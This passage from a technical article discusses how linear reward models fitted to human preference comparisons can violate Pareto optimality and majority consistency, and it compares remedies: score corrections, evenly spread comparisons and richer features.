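The total correction never exceeds η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, because we can always set all the weights to zero and space the corrections η apart around zero, in an order that respects the required pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half this total. They place the responses so close together that the linear part can contribute at most η/2 to any gap, and the corrections have to supply the rest. Choosing η around 1/m² keeps the total below a constant, but this does not mean that the linear part fits well, since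 dividing η by ten reduces the total by at least a factor of ten.

The corrections cannot be used for new responses, because each correction belongs to a particular response and does not depend on that response's features. If someone writes a fourth response with a feature value of 1.5, its linear score is 0.75η, but nothing determines its correction. A developer can therefore deploy only the weights. In the example, the weight alone ranks c above b, although everyone prefers b.

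The weights that need the smallest corrections are not always the best to deploy. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, four responses have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With η = 1, the program gives a weight of about −0.016, and the linear part reverses four of the six pairs, whereas any positive weight would reverse only two.

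A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty to the total it minimises:

λ Σ max(0, η − θ·(x(a) − x(b))),

where the sum runs over the required pairs. This charges the linear part for every pair that it reverses or leaves too close. In the example, λ = 30 leads to a weight of about 0.016 and two reversals, while the total correction rises from 3.03 to 4.95. Raising λ cannot increase the corrections forever. If D is the greatest distance between the two responses in any required pair, and d is the number of features, the total stays below (η + D√d)⌊m²/4⌋.

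The penalty measures shortfalls, not the number of reversals. A version that counts reversals can find the weights that produce the fewest, but it needs integer variables and becomes too slow for large problems.

Both versions treat a unanimous pair the same as a pair decided by three votes to two. The required pairs depend only on which alternative wins each pairwise vote, so the impossibility theorem for such rules applies to the weights. The deployed reward must therefore violate Pareto optimality on some profile, even when every voter is linear. A natural change would be to give unanimous pairs a heavier penalty.

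If the corrections are all zero, a linear reward satisfies every required pair. Nonzero corrections don't prove that none does, because the margin may be too wide. In the six-response example with ε = 0.05, the program returns the weights (1, 1) without corrections at η = 0.05, but it needs corrections at any larger margin. To prove that no linear reward works, we can look for positive multiples of the required differences that add up to zero. In the three-response example, preferring b to c gives a difference of −1 and preferring c to a gives 2. Twice the first plus the second is zero, so no weight can make both positive.

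### Measured violation rates

Nasipuri and colleagues tested these methods on the same groups of five people, whose rankings come from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine project. They used samples of 500 questions with four statements each, described each statement by 768 features, and removed the corrections before counting reversals.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
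|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Corrections with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The difference between the two corrected methods is small compared with the variation between samples.

Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they had used for fitting and do not describe a separate test set. Each question's four statements have three independent score gaps, so 500 questions have 1,500, and the linear reward had 768 weights to fit them. It could therefore have matched many preferences even if the features had little to do with what people wanted. The dataset contains 2,710 questions, enough to test the reward on new ones.

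When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the features, the ordinary fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than either corrected method:

| Features | Linear Bradley–Terry | Smallest corrections | Corrections with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 10.90% | 9.26% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 9.93% | 8.44% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 9.51% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 6.74% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |

This is probably because the Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to a 5–0 vote than to a 3–2 vote. The corrected methods treat the two alike, and they still did better on majority pairs at every size. With 768 features, they could satisfy nearly all the required pairs at once, so they rarely had to sacrifice one pair for another. Part of their lead at that size may also come from the Bradley–Terry optimiser stopping after at most 100 steps. On smaller samples of 100 questions, with 25 to 100 features,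 the penalised method and the ordinary fit always performed similarly on unanimous pairs.

The total correction follows a similar pattern. Without any reduction from the features, the corrections would total at most 4η per question, or 0.02 for 500 questions with η = 0.00001. The smallest-correction program needed a total of 0.0021 with 768 features, about a tenth of that maximum, but 0.0126 with 150 features.

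In the synthetic tests, Nasipuri and colleagues started from a reference ranking produced by a linear reward and drew voters' rankings scattered around it to varying degrees. With 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalised method had the lowest violation rates throughout, and its advantage over the Bradley–Terry fit grew as the voters' rankings became more scattered. With six responses and five features, neither corrected method produced any violations. Theory predicts this, because a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of d + 1 responses in general position.

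### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality over the whole feature space if the comparisons all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The proof also requires linear voters, at least two of whom have weights that point in different directions. The result holds for any loss that is convex, non-decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

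The proof is by contradiction. If the fitted weights oppose some direction that everyone prefers, turning them towards that direction without changing their length can reduce their angle to every voter's own weights. With evenly spread data, a voter's loss depends only on this angle and the length of the fitted weights, so every voter's loss falls. The original weights therefore cannot have been the best fit.

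For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can go further and work out where the weights point. If a voter prefers the direction x, and t = θ·x, the loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = log(eᵗᐟ² + e⁻ᵗᐟ²) − t/2.

The logarithm on the right is the same whichever way the voter chooses, and over evenly spread directions its total depends only on the length of θ. The directions that voter i prefers average out to a vector pointing the same way as the voter's weights. So the total loss is

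(a function of the length of θ) − k θ·(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where k is a positive constant and uᵢ is voter i's weights scaled to length 1. For any given length, the loss is smallest when θ points in the direction of the sum. This is a non-negative combination of the voters' weights, so it passes the test for all directions.

With two voters at (1, 1) and one at (−1, 0), the sum is about (0.41, 1.41), which passes but is not majority consistent. Two of the three voters have the same weights, so the reward would have to point in their direction, but it reverses 16% of the directions they prefer. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail even when the data is even, but they doubt that it is desirable here. With two opposing groups, it would make the reward jump from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the majority changed.

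The calculation also shows that the result holds despite some imperfections. If a voter mislabels a fixed share of comparisons, and that share is less than half, the voter's term in the sum shrinks but keeps its direction. Voters can also answer different questions, as long as each voter's questions are spread evenly across all directions.

The guarantee can fail when comparisons have unequal lengths. In a counterexample from Hollender and Kraiczy, two groups of almost equal size have almost opposite weights, and the comparisons trace out an ellipse, with vertical ones longer than horizontal ones. Suppose that 51% of the voters have weights at an angle of 45°, the rest are just short of 225°, and the ellipse is 10% taller than it is wide. A reward between the two groups' angles would satisfy Pareto optimality, but the fitted reward is at about 44.2°. It reverses every direction on which the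 voters agree, although these are only a tiny fraction of all directions because the groups are so opposed. Longer vertical comparisons have more influence on the vertical weight, but a smaller weight is also enough to produce the same gap in scores, and the second effect is stronger.

Developers can remove this problem by dividing every difference between two responses by its length before calculating the loss, which doesn't change a linear voter's preferences. In the six-response example, the ordinary fit gave weights of about (0.405, 0.129) and reversed the unanimous pair. With this change, the weights are about (0.36, 1.16), and the reward ranks all six responses as the majority does, with c′ above c. The drawback is that the gap between two responses' scores no longer predicts how people will vote on them.

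Equal lengths are not enough to restore the property if the directions are uneven. With the same two groups and only unit-length comparisons, the fit again moves to about 44° when vertical comparisons are a fifth less common than horizontal ones.

Directions are also harder to control, because a developer chooses which responses people compare but cannot freely choose how those responses differ in hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the differences vary most, and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons this takes. The theorem assumes continuous coverage and a linear reward.

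*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts researchers who can generate whatever data they need with analysts who receive a fixed log. These analysts can still equalise lengths and reweight comparisons, but reweighting cannot provide information about a direction that nobody compared.

### Using richer features

With enough features, a linear reward can give every response its own score. When fitted to balanced data, such a reward scores one response above another whenever everyone prefers the first. This can require up to m − 1 features for m responses, so 2,000 responses could require 1,999 features.

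Adding fewer features than that may do harm. If we describe the six responses by their second feature alone, the fitted ranking puts c′ above c, as every voter does, and ties only pairs on which the voters disagree. Adding the first feature moves c above c′.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe another cost. They compare a reward's loss with the lowest loss that any model could achieve by predicting each vote share separately, and split the excess into two parts:

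- The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses which people judge differently.
- The agreement cost comes from vote shares that no single set of scores can reproduce, for example because they form a cycle.

Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each with two-thirds of the votes. The best scores are equal and the excess is about 0.057 per comparison, whether the features distinguish all three responses or make y₁ and y₃ identical. In the first case the excess is all agreement cost, and in the second it is all embedding loss.

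Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that the richest features can be worse than simpler ones.

This conclusion needs qualifying because each larger set of features in their theory keeps all the information in the smaller one. Any reward available with the smaller set is therefore also available with the larger, so if the fit is complete, adding features cannot raise the total excess on the same data. If the excess is lowest for a set of intermediate size, that must come from how the scores were fitted or estimated.

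The agreement cost is also no reason to expect more Pareto violations. Unanimous preferences never form a cycle, and the cycles that Dong and colleagues measure are among disputed pairs. Features that are too coarse, however, can give two responses the same reward even when everyone prefers the same one. With rich features, the more serious risk is that the reward fits the annotators' mistakes and ranks new responses badly. The table of Habermas Machine results covers only pairs used for fitting, so its falling rates do not settle whether this happens.

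### Which remedy suits which situation

If the list of options is fixed, as when a company ranks 50 prepared answers, no linear reward is necessary. The Borda or Copeland rule already ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, and the score corrections add only a measure of how far the result is from linear.

When a reward is meant to apply a few written principles, a developer who can estimate the weights that represent each principle can add them up. The resulting reward passes the test in every direction, without evenly spread comparisons. The developer has to decide how much each principle counts, and Pareto optimality does not help with that. Errors in the estimates can also bring violations back.

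When many people have judged the same few hundred responses, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto suits a developer who wants majorities to prevail. A Bradley–Terry fit with constraints on the unanimous pairs suits one who cares about the size of each majority. Both need a reliable list of unanimous pairs, because a single labelling error can impose an order that someone opposes or leave the rule with no solution. If there is no solution, the penalised correction method still returns usable weights, ideally with a heavier penalty for unanimous pairs.

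For a large existing training pipeline, equalising the lengths of comparisons is the easiest fix to try, because it changes one line of the loss and needs no new data. If violations remain and involve responses with nearly identical features, the features probably leave out something people care about, and improving them is worth the effort. A developer who does not need scores can train towards a maximal lottery, which never includes a response that everyone ranks below another.
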